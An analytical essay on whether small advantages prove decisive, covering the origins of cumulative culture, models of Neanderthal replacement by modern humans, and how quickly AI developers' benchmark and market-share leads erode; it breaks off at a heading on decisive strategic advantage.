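People with brains as big as ours therefore spent about 96% of their history without farms. They had fire, hunted big game and crossed the sea to Australia, which set them somewhat apart from other large animals. But there were probably only a few million of them when farming began, and they lived on wild plants and animals. Their numbers have since grown more than a thousandfold with little change in the brain. Skull shapes suggest that the brain kept changing for a while after it stopped growing, which would shorten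 the delay before farming but not remove it. Most of today's gap in power between humans and chimpanzees opened long after the gap in brain size did.

Chimpanzees also have traditions. According to *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture*, they have cracked nuts with stone hammers for more than 4,000 years. Humans went from writing on clay tablets to building satellites in roughly the same period.

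### How copying errors limit a culture

One explanation is that humans copy each other more accurately. Suppose an individual invents a skill, and everyone who has the skill passes it on to one learner, who copies it correctly with probability f. This probability is the transmission fidelity. Counting the inventor, the number of individuals who ever have the skill averages

1 / (1 − f)

Raising f from 0.90 to 0.95 doubles this number, because it halves the failure rate. A skill that lasts longer has more chances to improve. Suppose each learner who copies the skill correctly has a 5% chance of also improving it, and the improved version is no harder to copy.

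| Chance of correct copying | Individuals who ever have the skill | Chance of an improvement before the skill dies out | Chance of ten improvements in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 31% | 1 in 120,000 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 49% | 1 in 1,300 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 83% | 1 in 6 |

Copying that is 10% more accurate thus makes a skill with ten improvements about 19,000 times as likely. The likelihood rises steeply with accuracy, but there is no threshold unless each skilled individual has several learners. With two learners each, the number of skilled individuals tends to grow when f is above 0.5 and shrink when it is below.

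Lewis and Laland tested the idea with a simulation. Each simulated culture started with two simple skills out of a possible ten. At every step, the culture invented another simple skill, combined two skills, modified one or lost one. It was more likely to lose less useful skills. After 5,000 steps, Lewis and Laland scored each culture on the number, complexity and usefulness of its skills.

The loss rate, which stood in for fidelity, explained 75% of the variation in these scores on its own. The rate of combination explained 30% and the rate of modification about 10%, while the rate of new inventions made no detectable difference. Skills accumulated only when losses made up no more than half of all events, with a large jump as the loss rate fell from 0.5 to 0.4.

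That threshold is largely built into the model. Three of the four kinds of event add a skill and the fourth removes one, so a culture will tend to grow whenever losses are less than half of all events. In a second set of simulations, where the rates varied independently, loss was still the most important factor. But nobody had measured typical copying fidelity for any species, so Lewis and Laland had no real values to use in the model. The simulation shows only that a modest improvement in copying could have started cumulative culture.

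Another objection is that a skill can last much longer without a similar increase in the number of skills a species can copy. Catching a fish is easier to copy than building a house. If skills are spread evenly from easy to hard, slightly better copying lets a species copy only a few more of them, and its culture should grow gradually. The objection is weaker for skills that depend on each other, since someone who can't make string can't make a net. It is weaker still for language and teaching, which make nearly every other skill easier to copy.

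Cumulative culture may also have been hard to start. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* describes a simulation in which brains and learning evolve together. When social learning was already widespread, large brains and heavy reliance on social learning evolved under many conditions once the fidelity of copying was above 85%. When most individuals began by learning alone, which is more plausible, the required fidelity was close to 100%. The simulation was deliberately set up to disadvantage social learning, so these figures may be too high. Still, it suggests that cumulative culture might be rare, even if it is very useful, because an animal gains little from being good at copying when its neighbours know nothing worth copying.

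### Population size and the Tasmanian case

The number of people learning from each other may matter as much as how well they copy. In Henrich (2004), *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich modelled a group in which everyone tries to copy its most skilled member. Most learners do worse than their model, but a lucky few do better, and the next generation copies the best of them. The change in average skill per generation is

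Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

With more learners, someone is more likely to surpass the old expert. Skill improves only if N is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577), where N is the number of learners, α is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, and β is how much the copies vary. A harder skill therefore needs a larger group to sustain it.

For example, take β = 1 and suppose the number of learners drops from 4,000 to 1,000.

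| Skill | α | Change with 4,000 learners | Change with 1,000 learners | Learners needed to keep the skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler | 7 | +1.9 | +0.5 | about 620 |
| More complex | 8 | +0.9 | −0.5 | about 1,670 |

The smaller group keeps improving at the simpler skill while it loses the more complex one. By the same formula, a group of 50 learners could sustain only skills with an α below 4.5. So even if chimpanzees copied as well as people do, living in small communities might limit what they can accumulate.

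Henrich applied the model to Tasmania. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. There were about 4,000 Tasmanians when Europeans arrived, and Henrich estimates that this gave a pool of 800 to 1,000 learners for a given skill. They had about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had most of these and hundreds more. At one site, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago, and none from after about 3,500 years ago. But stone tools became somewhat finer, as the model predicts for simpler skills.

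The climate doesn't seem to explain the difference. The people of Tierra del Fuego lived in a colder place with similar food, but they had bows, nets, barbed spears and sewn clothing. Their bone-tipped arrows took 14 steps and seven tools to make. Their population was also at least twice as large as Tasmania's.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject both the model and the example. They argue that bone points are the only artefacts Tasmanians are known to have given up, and that these were easy to make. Tasmanians went on making woven baskets and waterproof shelters, and passed on many songs and stories. Vaesen and colleagues also describe seaworthy bark canoes, while Henrich describes crude rafts that women had to pull while swimming. Henrich counted fishing among the losses too, but he acknowledged that the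 old fish bones might have come from the stomachs of butchered seals.

The model's main assumption, that people learn from the best expert, is also doubtful. In small societies, people seem to learn many skills from their parents instead. Henrich showed that learning partly from parents slows the change without changing the threshold. But if everyone learned only from a parent, or copied whatever was most common, population size would make no difference.

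Wider tests have given mixed results. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that compared population size with at least one other possible cause, and in six of them population size had no effect. Four of those six linked complex toolkits only to environmental risk. Mark Collard, one of the critics, had earlier found the opposite in 40 societies of farmers and herders, where the larger societies had richer and more complex toolkits (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*). That could be because larger societies have more specialists, who can spend longer practising.

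Laboratory results also conflict. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* describes an experiment in which people made paper planes after seeing one, two or four earlier designs. The planes improved over generations only when people saw one design, possibly because several were too much to remember. But *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* cites other experiments in which larger or partly connected groups accumulated more improvements, and in which teaching and language helped. A larger group probably helps only if its members can find and learn what the best of them know.

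On balance, Tasmania is weak evidence for Henrich's model. But the Tasmanian case isn't needed to show that a group can lose a skill without any change in its members' brains.

### What animals can learn from each other

Many researchers used to argue that apes can't copy know-how at all. In this view, a chimpanzee that watches another use a tool may learn where to look or what to pick up, but works out the technique on its own. To test this, researchers need a skill that animals can learn from each other but don't invent alone.

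van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, gave 66 chimpanzees at a Zambian sanctuary a kind of vending machine. A chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open while putting the ball inside, and push the drawer back in to release peanuts. In three months, with about 75 balls lying nearby, none of them worked it out. (Both groups did once break the lid off and eat the peanuts.)

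The researchers then trained one female in each group. Over 39 two-hour sessions, 14 other chimpanzees learned the skill, each after seeing it at least nine times. They were only 22% of the untrained chimpanzees, and one that never learned, Renate, watched 406 successful attempts. The number of skilled chimpanzees still rose from 2 to 16 because many others watched each expert, which shows that a skill can spread even when individuals are poor at copying it.

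Bumblebees can also learn from each other a behaviour they don't seem to work out alone. In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (Bridges, Royka and colleagues, 2024), bees had to push a blue tab out of the way and then a red one to open a box and reach sugar water. Three colonies had access to the boxes for 12 or 24 days without a trained bee, and no bee opened one. Even the trained bees wouldn't push the blue tab until the researchers put a temporary reward under it. Yet 5 of 15 observers learned both steps from a trained bee without ever getting a reward for the first.

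These results refute the claim that only humans can learn from others what they didn't invent alone, although the animals had only weeks or months to try inventing the techniques themselves. If bumblebees can learn from others in this way, that ability can't be what sets humans apart. The results don't show cumulative culture, however, because humans designed both techniques and no animal built on them.

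There are limits to what apes learn by watching. *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make and use sharp stone tools* reports this result for four chimpanzees at the same sanctuary, though the demonstrators were human, which may have made learning harder. However, *Chimpanzee culture beyond the conspicuous* (Slania, Gómez-Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence that wild chimpanzees learn many kinds of behaviour by watching others.

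Some animal traditions improve over time. A young Japanese macaque called Imo began rinsing sweet potatoes in a stream in 1953. Within a decade other macaques were dipping theirs in seawater between bites, perhaps for the taste. Bighorn sheep that people moved to new areas didn't migrate at first, but over decades they travelled further and got better at reaching fresh grass. *The evolution of the concepts of ‘primate culture’ in Western science*, a 2026 review, describes cumulative culture in primates as still an open question.

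Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, conclude that neither accumulation nor accurate copying is unique to humans. They think the important difference is that human culture has no obvious limit on what it can include. The Conversation's *How are Humans Different From Other Animals?* explains that animal cultures affect a few activities, such as feeding and courtship, while human cultures keep adding new ones.

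*Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena* (Derex, 2022) distinguishes two ways a culture can improve. It can get better at using the natural phenomena it already exploits, as with straighter arrows, or start to exploit new ones, as with electric motors. A culture that only does the first will eventually run out of room to improve. Homing pigeons found shorter routes home when researchers replaced their partners one at a time, but no route can be shorter than a straight line.

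Open-endedness describes the difference between human and animal cultures better than accumulation does, but it doesn't by itself explain why human minds can keep finding new things to copy.

### The information-capacity account

Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024) start their explanation with the individual in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*. They argue that human brains evolved to store more information per unit of time and to pass more of it between systems such as memory, attention and learning. They reject what they call "silver bullet" theories, which credit human success to a single special adaptation such as grammar or an understanding of other minds. Each of these theories explains only one human strength.

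Their account predicts that other animals will have some success even at abilities thought to be uniquely human, that humans will do better on very basic tests of memory and learning, and that small increases in capacity will sometimes make new kinds of behaviour possible.

The first prediction is a weak test, because most theories of gradual evolution share it. The evidence for the second is more useful. Cantlon and Piantadosi review many simple tasks on which people remember more or learn faster, and a special gift for grammar wouldn't explain those results. A puzzle-box experiment illustrates the third. Some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned one- or two-stage solutions from others, but only children aged three and four learned the three-stage solution. An animal that can keep two things in mind may fail every time at a task that requires three, so a small difference in capacity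 can look like a missing ability.

A simple version of the theory predicts that toddlers should have beaten chimpanzees on physical tasks too, so their tie counts against it. The tie isn't strong evidence, because it depended heavily on a single trial with a rake. The timeline is a bigger problem, since greater capacity can't explain why human power grew so much in the last 12,000 years, long after brains had stopped growing.

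Culture can explain that delay, but not why chimpanzees didn't take the same path. The two accounts are therefore compatible, and Cantlon and Piantadosi say theirs fits well with cultural theories that also give a large role to learning and memory. Greater capacity could work partly by helping people copy techniques more accurately, since a moderately better memory for single steps makes long techniques far easier to pass on. A learner with a 90% chance of copying each step correctly would get all 14 steps of making a Fuegian arrow right 23% of the time. At 95% per step, this rises to 49%, and at 99%, to 87%.

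The accounts differ on what holds chimpanzees back. If the main obstacle is that they rarely teach and have no language, good teaching should let them build up much more complex skills with the brains they have. They should instead fail once a task has too many parts, however well they are taught, if the main obstacle is limited mental capacity. A few apes that people raised and taught intensively for years learned up to a few hundred symbols but never a human language, which suggests that a lack of teaching isn't the only obstacle.

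Capacity also limits how far culture can grow. *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution* points out that each generation has to learn what earlier ones accumulated, which takes more effort as the culture becomes more complex. But according to *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain*, people have made learning easier by simplifying techniques and discovering general principles, and explicit teaching tends to increase as cultures become more complex.

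### One small difference or several larger ones

By the time culture took off, individual humans already differed substantially from chimpanzees. They had brains three times as large, could probably hold more in mind at once, and at some point acquired language. The archaeological record also doesn't look like the result of one sudden change. Hand axes appeared about 1.6 million years after the first known use of stone flakes, and the spears and hearths of 300,000 years ago came another 1.5 million years after that. Wood and hide rarely survive, so early cultures were surely richer than their stone tools suggest, but this is still very slow progress if humans had just crossed a sharp threshold.

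I expect there was a threshold, because a culture can't grow unless it gains skills faster than it loses them. But several moderate differences together could have taken our ancestors past it. Suppose a group gains 40 skills in the time it would lose 50. Better memory that cuts the losses by 15%, to 42.5, isn't enough to make its culture grow, and neither is greater inventiveness that raises the gains by 15%, to 46. With both changes, the group gains 46 skills and loses 42.5, so its culture starts to grow. Whichever change came second would look like the cause of all the later growth, even though it wouldn't have been enough without the first.

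## Whether a small advantage let modern humans replace Neanderthals

Neanderthals are a better test of what a small cognitive gap does than chimpanzees, which differ from humans in too many ways. Stanford University's *Human culture, not smarts, may have overwhelmed Neanderthals, say Stanford researchers* (2016) describes Neanderthal brains as essentially the same size as ours. Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia from at least 430,000 years ago and disappeared about 40,000 years ago, a few thousand years after modern humans spread into Europe.

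### How fast a small advantage spreads

Suppose two groups compete for the same land, and one grows faster than the other by a fraction s each generation. If the faster group makes up a share p of the total, the odds in its favour are p/(1 − p). After t generations,

odds = starting odds × e^(st)

To go from 1% of the population to 99%, the odds have to rise from 1/99 to 99, a factor of 9,801. The natural logarithm of 9,801 is about 9.2, so this takes 9.2/s generations. The table assumes 25 years per generation.

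| Advantage per generation (s) | Generations from 1% to 99% | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9,200 | 230,000 |
| 0.01 | 920 | 23,000 |
| 0.033 | 280 | 7,000 |
| 0.1 | 92 | 2,300 |

The starting share matters much less than s. A group that starts at 0.1% instead of 1% needs only about a quarter more time.

*Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* (Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues, 2026) dates the start of the overlap with modern humans in that region to about 47,000 years ago, roughly 7,000 years before Neanderthals disappeared. *Modeling the Disappearance of the Neanderthals Using Concepts of Population Dynamics* (Roberts and Bricher, 2018) allows only 5,000 years for Europe as a whole. An advantage of 3–5% per generation would fit either estimate. Modern human parents would have had to raise about 2.1 children to adulthood for every 2 that Neanderthal parents raised.

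The 3% advantage is in population growth, not ability. Nobody knows how much an improvement in planning or memory would have increased the number of surviving children, and resistance to a disease could have had the same effect. The calculation also assumes that one group shrank as the other grew. If the two had lived on different foods, Neanderthals could have fallen to 1% of the total population without falling in number.

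### Models in which modern humans had an advantage

The archaeologist Ezra Zubrow published an early model in 1989. Roberts and Bricher report that he ran more than 300 trials with different population sizes, growth rates and chances of contact. In almost all of them, Neanderthals died out 2,500 to 7,500 years after meeting modern humans. But Zubrow assumed that contact always harmed the Neanderthals, so the model can't show whether they really were at a disadvantage.

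In Zubrow's second model, from 2000, Neanderthals had a mortality rate about 2% higher than modern humans and died out within 1,000 to 7,500 years, or about 40 to 300 generations. If the 2% is an advantage per generation, the formula implies that modern humans would need 230 generations, or 5,750 years, just to go from half the population to 99%. The faster extinctions therefore probably result largely from his other assumptions, which again included harmful contact.

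A difference of 2% would be too small to detect in the few skeletons that survive. The anthropologist Erik Trinkaus found similar patterns of adult mortality in Neanderthals and modern humans. He concluded in Discover's *Short-Lived?* that any demographic advantage must have come from higher fertility or fewer deaths among the young.

Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki (2016), in *An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans*, asked whether a more advanced culture could have been enough, even if the two species were equally intelligent. Their model builds on a standard equation for competing species. For Neanderthals it is

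dN/dt = rN × (1 − (N + bH) / K)

N and H are the numbers of Neanderthals and modern humans, r is the Neanderthals' maximum growth rate, and K is how many Neanderthals the land can support. The overlap b is how much one more modern human competes with Neanderthals, relative to how much one more Neanderthal does. It would be 1 if the two groups lived in exactly the same way.

Better tools let the same land support more people. Once modern humans have filled the land, Neanderthals decline if b times the number of modern humans is greater than K. Here K is the number of Neanderthals the land could support without modern humans, and b is the share of a Neanderthal's resources that each modern human takes. The more the two groups rely on the same resources, the smaller the advantage modern humans need to replace Neanderthals.

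| Overlap (b) | How many more modern humans than Neanderthals the land must support |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.8 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 11% |
| 0.99 | 1% |

If the advantage is smaller than this, the two species can coexist. The overlap was probably large, because both hunted big herbivores such as reindeer. According to Roberts and Bricher, the main difference in diet was that modern humans ate more fish. Some researchers think Neanderthals kept more to woodland. Nobody has measured b, so the size of the advantage needed is unknown.

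In Gilpin's model, larger populations also invent more. Wakano, Gilpin and colleagues explain in *Ecocultural range-expansion scenarios for the replacement or assimilation of Neanderthals* (2018) that this gives each species two stable states, a large population with an advanced culture or a small one with a simpler culture. Accidents of history can determine which state a species reaches, so two species with identical minds could have very different cultures when they met.

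A small group with an advanced culture can displace a larger group, but it must grow before it loses the skills a small population can't sustain. This helps explain why Gilpin and colleagues found displacement more likely when populations grow faster than cultures change.

Popular Archaeology's *Supercomputer model simulations reveal cause of Neanderthal extinction* reports that, in a simulation from South Korea's Institute for Basic Science, only competition could explain the rapid extinction. Neither abrupt climate change nor interbreeding was enough. For competition to explain it, modern humans had to be significantly better at exploiting food, not just slightly better.

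### Models with no advantage

Kolodny and Feldman (2017), in *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration*, assumed that neither species had any advantage. Their model divides Europe into territories with one band of people in each. Every so often a band dies out, and a copy of another band, chosen at random, takes its place. Occasionally the replacement is a band of modern humans from Africa.

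If bands migrate only from Africa to Europe, modern humans are certain to replace Neanderthals eventually, because they can return each time they die out in Europe and Neanderthals can't. This follows directly from the assumption of one-way migration, so the results with migration in both directions are more informative. When bands in both places were equally likely to migrate, the odds that modern humans would win were roughly the square of the ratio of the African population to the European one. With twice as many bands in Africa, the odds were about four to one.

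The model must also allow replacement to happen within the time the two species coexisted. For a European population of 5,000 in bands of 50, Kolodny and Feldman found that it fits 12,000 years of coexistence as long as territories changed hands at least about once every 500 years. If the overlap lasted only 7,000 years, territories would have had to change hands about once every 290 years. That rate is plausible, but the figures available for comparison come mostly from much larger, settled farming groups.

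Chance can also overwhelm a real advantage. Suppose Neanderthals hold all 100 territories in a region, and one band of modern humans takes one of them. With no advantage, the band's descendants have a 1% chance of eventually taking all 100. That chance rises to only 1.6% if modern human bands are 1% better at filling vacant territories, and to 9% if they are 10% better. The number of attempts at settlement can therefore matter more than a small advantage.

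Neanderthals might have died out without competition. In *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient* (2019), Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues simulated small populations with three problems: inbreeding, difficulty finding mates, and random runs of deaths or single-sex births. The populations started with 50 to 5,000 people, according to Popular Archaeology's *Inbreeding and population/demographic shifts could have led to Neanderthal extinction*. Inbreeding alone wiped out only the smallest population, but the three problems together could wipe out all of them within 10,000 years.

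Scimex's *Did declining fertility wipe out the Neanderthals?* describes another model in which a 2.7% fall in fertility led to extinction within 10,000 years, and an 8% fall within 4,000. These models show how fragile small populations are, but they don't explain why Neanderthals survived several ice ages and then disappeared soon after modern humans arrived.

### What ancient DNA adds

The newest DNA evidence also counts against inbreeding as the main cause of Neanderthal extinction. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues obtained genetic data from 27 Neanderthals who lived in Belgium and France less than about 52,500 years ago. Their best-preserved genome showed no sign of recent mating between close relatives, unlike genomes from Neanderthals in Siberia. Harmful mutations had not built up over time either. *The Neanderthal extinction mystery just got even stranger* (Day, 2026) quotes one of the researchers,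 Benjamin Peter, as saying that this population "does not seem to be dying out".

Other late Neanderthals may have been worse off. *Skeletal Anomalies in The Neandertal Family of El Sidrón (Spain)* presents evidence of inbreeding in bones from a Spanish cave. Kuta (2026), in *What Killed the Neanderthals?*, describes research finding that most Neanderthals from 60,000 to 40,000 years ago came from one lineage and had very similar DNA. The Belgian genome is also much less diverse than the genomes of people today. Because Neanderthals lived in small populations for a long time, they may have had more harmful mutations than modern humans. This would have given modern humans an advantage that need not involve intelligence.

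The two species also had children together. All 13 known modern human genomes from Eurasia that are more than 40,000 years old contain Neanderthal DNA, and four of those people had a Neanderthal ancestor only 4 to 10 generations back. But none of the 16 Neanderthals from the last 50,000 years with suitable DNA had recent modern human ancestry. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, such as mixed children growing up mainly in modern human groups.

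Interbreeding doesn't easily explain why Neanderthals disappeared. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (Amadei, Lin and Fattorini, 2025) calculated that repeated small arrivals of modern humans could have almost completely replaced Neanderthal DNA in 10,000 to 30,000 years, which is too slow for a 7,000-year overlap in Europe. Earlier contact elsewhere could have given the process more time, but late Neanderthals should still have carried more and more modern human DNA, and that DNA is missing.

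Population size probably mattered more than a small advantage. In November 2026 Marco Vidal-Cordasco and colleagues published a simulation of Europe between 55,000 and 27,000 years ago, estimating food supplies from climate models and animal remains (RexMolón, *Extinción de los neandertales*). According to *What 15,520 simulations say about Neanderthal extinction* (2026), climate rarely drove the Neanderthals extinct unless the modern human population grew large. Modern humans occupied places where Neanderthals could otherwise have recovered after a bad period. ABC Color's *Un estudio vincula la expansión del Homo sapiens con la desaparición neandertal* (2026) adds that contact between Neanderthal groups had helped them survive such periods.

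### Whether Neanderthals were less intelligent

The main evidence for a cognitive difference is archaeological. Tools became much more complex and art much more common around the time modern humans replaced Neanderthals in Europe and over the following 10,000 years. Population densities rose two- to tenfold in many places. Wakano and colleagues say most archaeologists think modern humans had more advanced technology, perhaps because they had greater cognitive abilities, but others see no substantial difference in technology or cognitive ability.

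The timing makes this evidence hard to interpret. Kolodny and Feldman point out that researchers often compare Neanderthal sites with later modern human ones. In the Levant, where both species lived before the replacement, their tools are indistinguishable. The full set of new tools and art did not appear in Siberia, East Asia and Australia until 10,000 to 20,000 years later. Kolodny and Feldman suggest that the cultural changes may have resulted from modern humans' expansion and contact with Neanderthals, rather than causing the expansion.

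Neanderthals may also have made art. In 2018 Dirk Hoffmann and colleagues dated mineral crusts on top of paintings in three Spanish caves and concluded that some of the art was at least 64,000 years old, long before the earliest evidence of modern humans in Spain. Critics replied that water can wash uranium out of such crusts and make them seem older than they are. Researchers also disagree about whether Neanderthals buried their dead. At Spy in Belgium, the way the bones were still connected suggests deliberate burial, but some question this.

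Genetic experiments have found possible differences in how modern human and Neanderthal brains developed. Nearly all living people have a version of the gene *TKTL1* whose protein differs from the Neanderthal one by a single amino acid. In 2022 Anneline Pinson and colleagues reported that, in mouse and ferret embryos, the modern version produced more of a type of stem cell that makes neurons. When they put the Neanderthal version into lab-grown human brain tissue, the tissue produced fewer of these cells. But Roberto Herai and colleagues replied that some living people carry the Neanderthal version, and nobody has shown that they think differently.

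In 2021 Cleber Trujillo and colleagues tested another gene, *NOVA1*, and found that brain tissue with the ancient version grew into smaller clumps with rougher surfaces. Tomislav Maricic and colleagues then argued that the gene editing might have damaged one copy of the gene in some of the cells. Even if both results are right, a clump of tissue can't show whether an adult Neanderthal was worse at planning a hunt or learning a language.

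The early history of contact is evidence against a large inborn advantage. Modern humans had reached the Levant by 120,000 years ago, and the two species' ranges may have overlapped there for tens of thousands of years. With an advantage of 3.3% per generation, modern humans should have replaced Neanderthals there in about 7,000 years. Perhaps Neanderthals coped better with local conditions, or modern humans' advantage came later, from culture, numbers or a new mutation.

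### What the replacement is evidence for

Roberts and Bricher ran their own model under four different explanations for the extinction, and in all four the Neanderthals died out within about 5,000 years of modern humans' arrival. So a model that produces the right extinction date is poor evidence for any one of these explanations.

The fact that modern humans replaced Neanderthals is also weak evidence that they had an advantage. In one of Kolodny and Feldman's simulations, Africa had ten times as many bands as Europe, equal numbers migrated each way, and modern humans won about 90% of the time with no advantage. If an advantage would have made their victory certain, someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance they had one should raise that estimate only to about 53% on learning that they won.

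The case for small advantages rests on arithmetic instead. If two groups live in nearly the same way, one that grows a few percent faster will replace the other if it keeps that lead for hundreds of generations. Modern humans may have had such a lead over Neanderthals, but it could have come from larger numbers, better tools or fewer harmful mutations, without any difference in intelligence.

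## Whether a lead of a few months between AI developers is decisive

A population that grows a few percent faster than its rival can take thousands of years to replace it. AI developers overtake each other within months, so a leader has little time to turn its advantage into lasting power.

### How far apart the developers are

Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), five points above the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI estimated that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a five-point gain takes a little over four months.

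Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and by 17 November OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it at the top of the index, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). Converting points into months shows how much ordinary progress a lead represents, but not when a rival will catch up, because the rival may have its next model almost ready.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166 in October, level with Claude Fable 5.1 and slightly below the two models then tied for first.

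Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. Raschka (2026) measures their lag in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, compared with 368 for Fable 5.2. A closed model had first reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Kimi came out, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model.

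| Comparison (2026) | Gap in points | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, 9 November | 5 (ECI) | About 4, by the trend |
| Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November | Roughly 0 (ECI) | Roughly 0 |
| Best closed and best open-weight model, 3 December | 31 (Progress Index) | 3 |
| Best closed model and best American open-weight model (Amazon's Ergo), 3 December | 45 (Progress Index) | 6 |

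Most other estimates of the open-weight lag are a bit longer. Mozilla estimates that Chinese models are four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware (*China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag in cybersecurity, where a small lead might matter most.

It isn't clear that the lag is shrinking. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026) fitted a line to the lag on Artificial Analysis's main index and projected that the lag would reach zero on that date. He didn't believe the projection, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed at just under five months. On the predicted day, the lag measured by Raschka was still three months, though he used a different index.

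### How uncertain the gaps are

The conversion from points to months depends on the period used to measure the rate of progress. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* gives a score of 153 for a Google model that was the best available in November 2025, and 173 for the best model about a year later. At that rate of 20 points a year, a five-point lead equals three months, compared with four months at about 15 points a year.

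Epoch also fits all the scores together, so new results can shift the score of a model that hasn't changed. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave GPT-6 Astra 166 points, three fewer than it had in November. Claude Opus 4.5 has gone from 149.9 to 152, though neither model had changed. A lead of one or two points therefore means very little.

A company can also lead overall but trail in a particular kind of work. In Lee's comparison, GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 by two points on the main index but behind it by three on software engineering. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on tasks from 11 fields, including chip design and finance, but called it bad at software engineering. If gaining greater power depends on software, the overall leader may not be the most important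 company to watch.

The distances between models on such scales are also much less certain than their order. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a separate capability scale and then removed six benchmarks that models might have seen in training. The ranking hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old and new versions, but a price index calculated from the revised scale fell much more slowly under two of three methods.

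### Models that companies hold back

All these gaps compare models that outsiders can test. Linford (2026), in *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust*, reports that when Anthropic released Fable 5.2, it kept Mythos 5.2, a version without the same safeguards, for vetted groups. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that testers couldn't test the earlier Mythos 5 at all. The safeguards on its public counterpart, Fable 5, sent about 8% of the tasks in one index to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the public score partly reflected Opus 4.8's performance.

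Delays between finishing a model and releasing it can hide a lead or create a false one. Suppose two companies release equally good models on the same day, but one finished its model four months ago and the other last week. Their public scores are tied, although the first company is about four months ahead. If the company that waits longer to release instead appears four months behind, the two may be level. The direction of the error is more predictable in comparisons between open-weight and closed models. Closed developers probably hold their best models back for longer, so the real gap is probably longer than Raschka's three months.

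### What a small lead is worth to customers

The best evidence on the effects of small leads comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch between AI models by changing one line of text. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) combines OpenRouter's weekly sales from February 2024 to October 2026 with a capability score for each model to estimate how strongly capability affects buyers' choices, allowing for price, speed and the general popularity of the model's developer.

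In one study, a lead of one standard deviation in capability (measured across models on sale) multiplied a model's odds of being chosen by e^2.74, or about 15. The best models improved by 1.03 standard deviations a year, so a lead of that size is about a year's progress.

A more typical lead is 0.3 standard deviations, which is about three and a half months of progress. It multiplies the odds by e^(2.74 × 0.3), or 2.3. A company that has 27% of the market and is level with its main rivals has odds of 27 to 73. The lead raises them to about 61 to 73, which gives the company 46% of the market. If it falls behind by the same amount, its share drops to 14%.

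So a lead of a few months is worth a lot of money while it lasts. Zhang and colleagues call the rate at which a model loses ground by standing still the "Red Queen" rate, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. It is

sensitivity to capability × (1 − own share) × rivals' yearly improvement

For a typical leading model, with 1.6% of the market, the formula gives a rate of decline of 2.74 × 0.984 × 1.03, or 2.78 a year on a logarithmic scale. At that rate, a model that doesn't change falls from 1.6% of the market to about 0.1% in a year. The measured rate was 2.56, so the formula fits reasonably well. Newer models from other companies took about four-fifths of the lost share.

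The market was growing quickly, so a smaller share didn't always mean less income. The typical leading model still on sale after a year earned about as much on OpenRouter as it had soon after launch. OpenRouter's customers can also switch models unusually easily. The value of a lead depends on what they use the model for. A leading model's share halved in nine weeks in programming and 29 weeks in role-play, but didn't fall in translation.

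Competitors also catch up quickly on price. Zhu found that between January 2025 and July 2026 the posted price of a given level of capability fell by about 40% a year, with other methods giving roughly 29% to 59%. Zhang and colleagues, who weighted models by use, found a rate of 71% over a longer period. In both studies, the savings came from new models that offered more capability for similar money, while the prices of existing models fell much less or rose. A company that relies on one model's lead will soon face a rival selling the same capability for less.

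Companies hold their market positions longer than individual models do. Anthropic had the highest weekly revenue on OpenRouter in 106 of 116 weeks, because it kept releasing new models. But its share moved between a third and two-thirds, and three companies kept more than 5% each throughout the last year Zhang and colleagues examined. An advantage can double a company's sales and still be far from decisive, because customers still have alternatives.

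### Decisive strategic advantage

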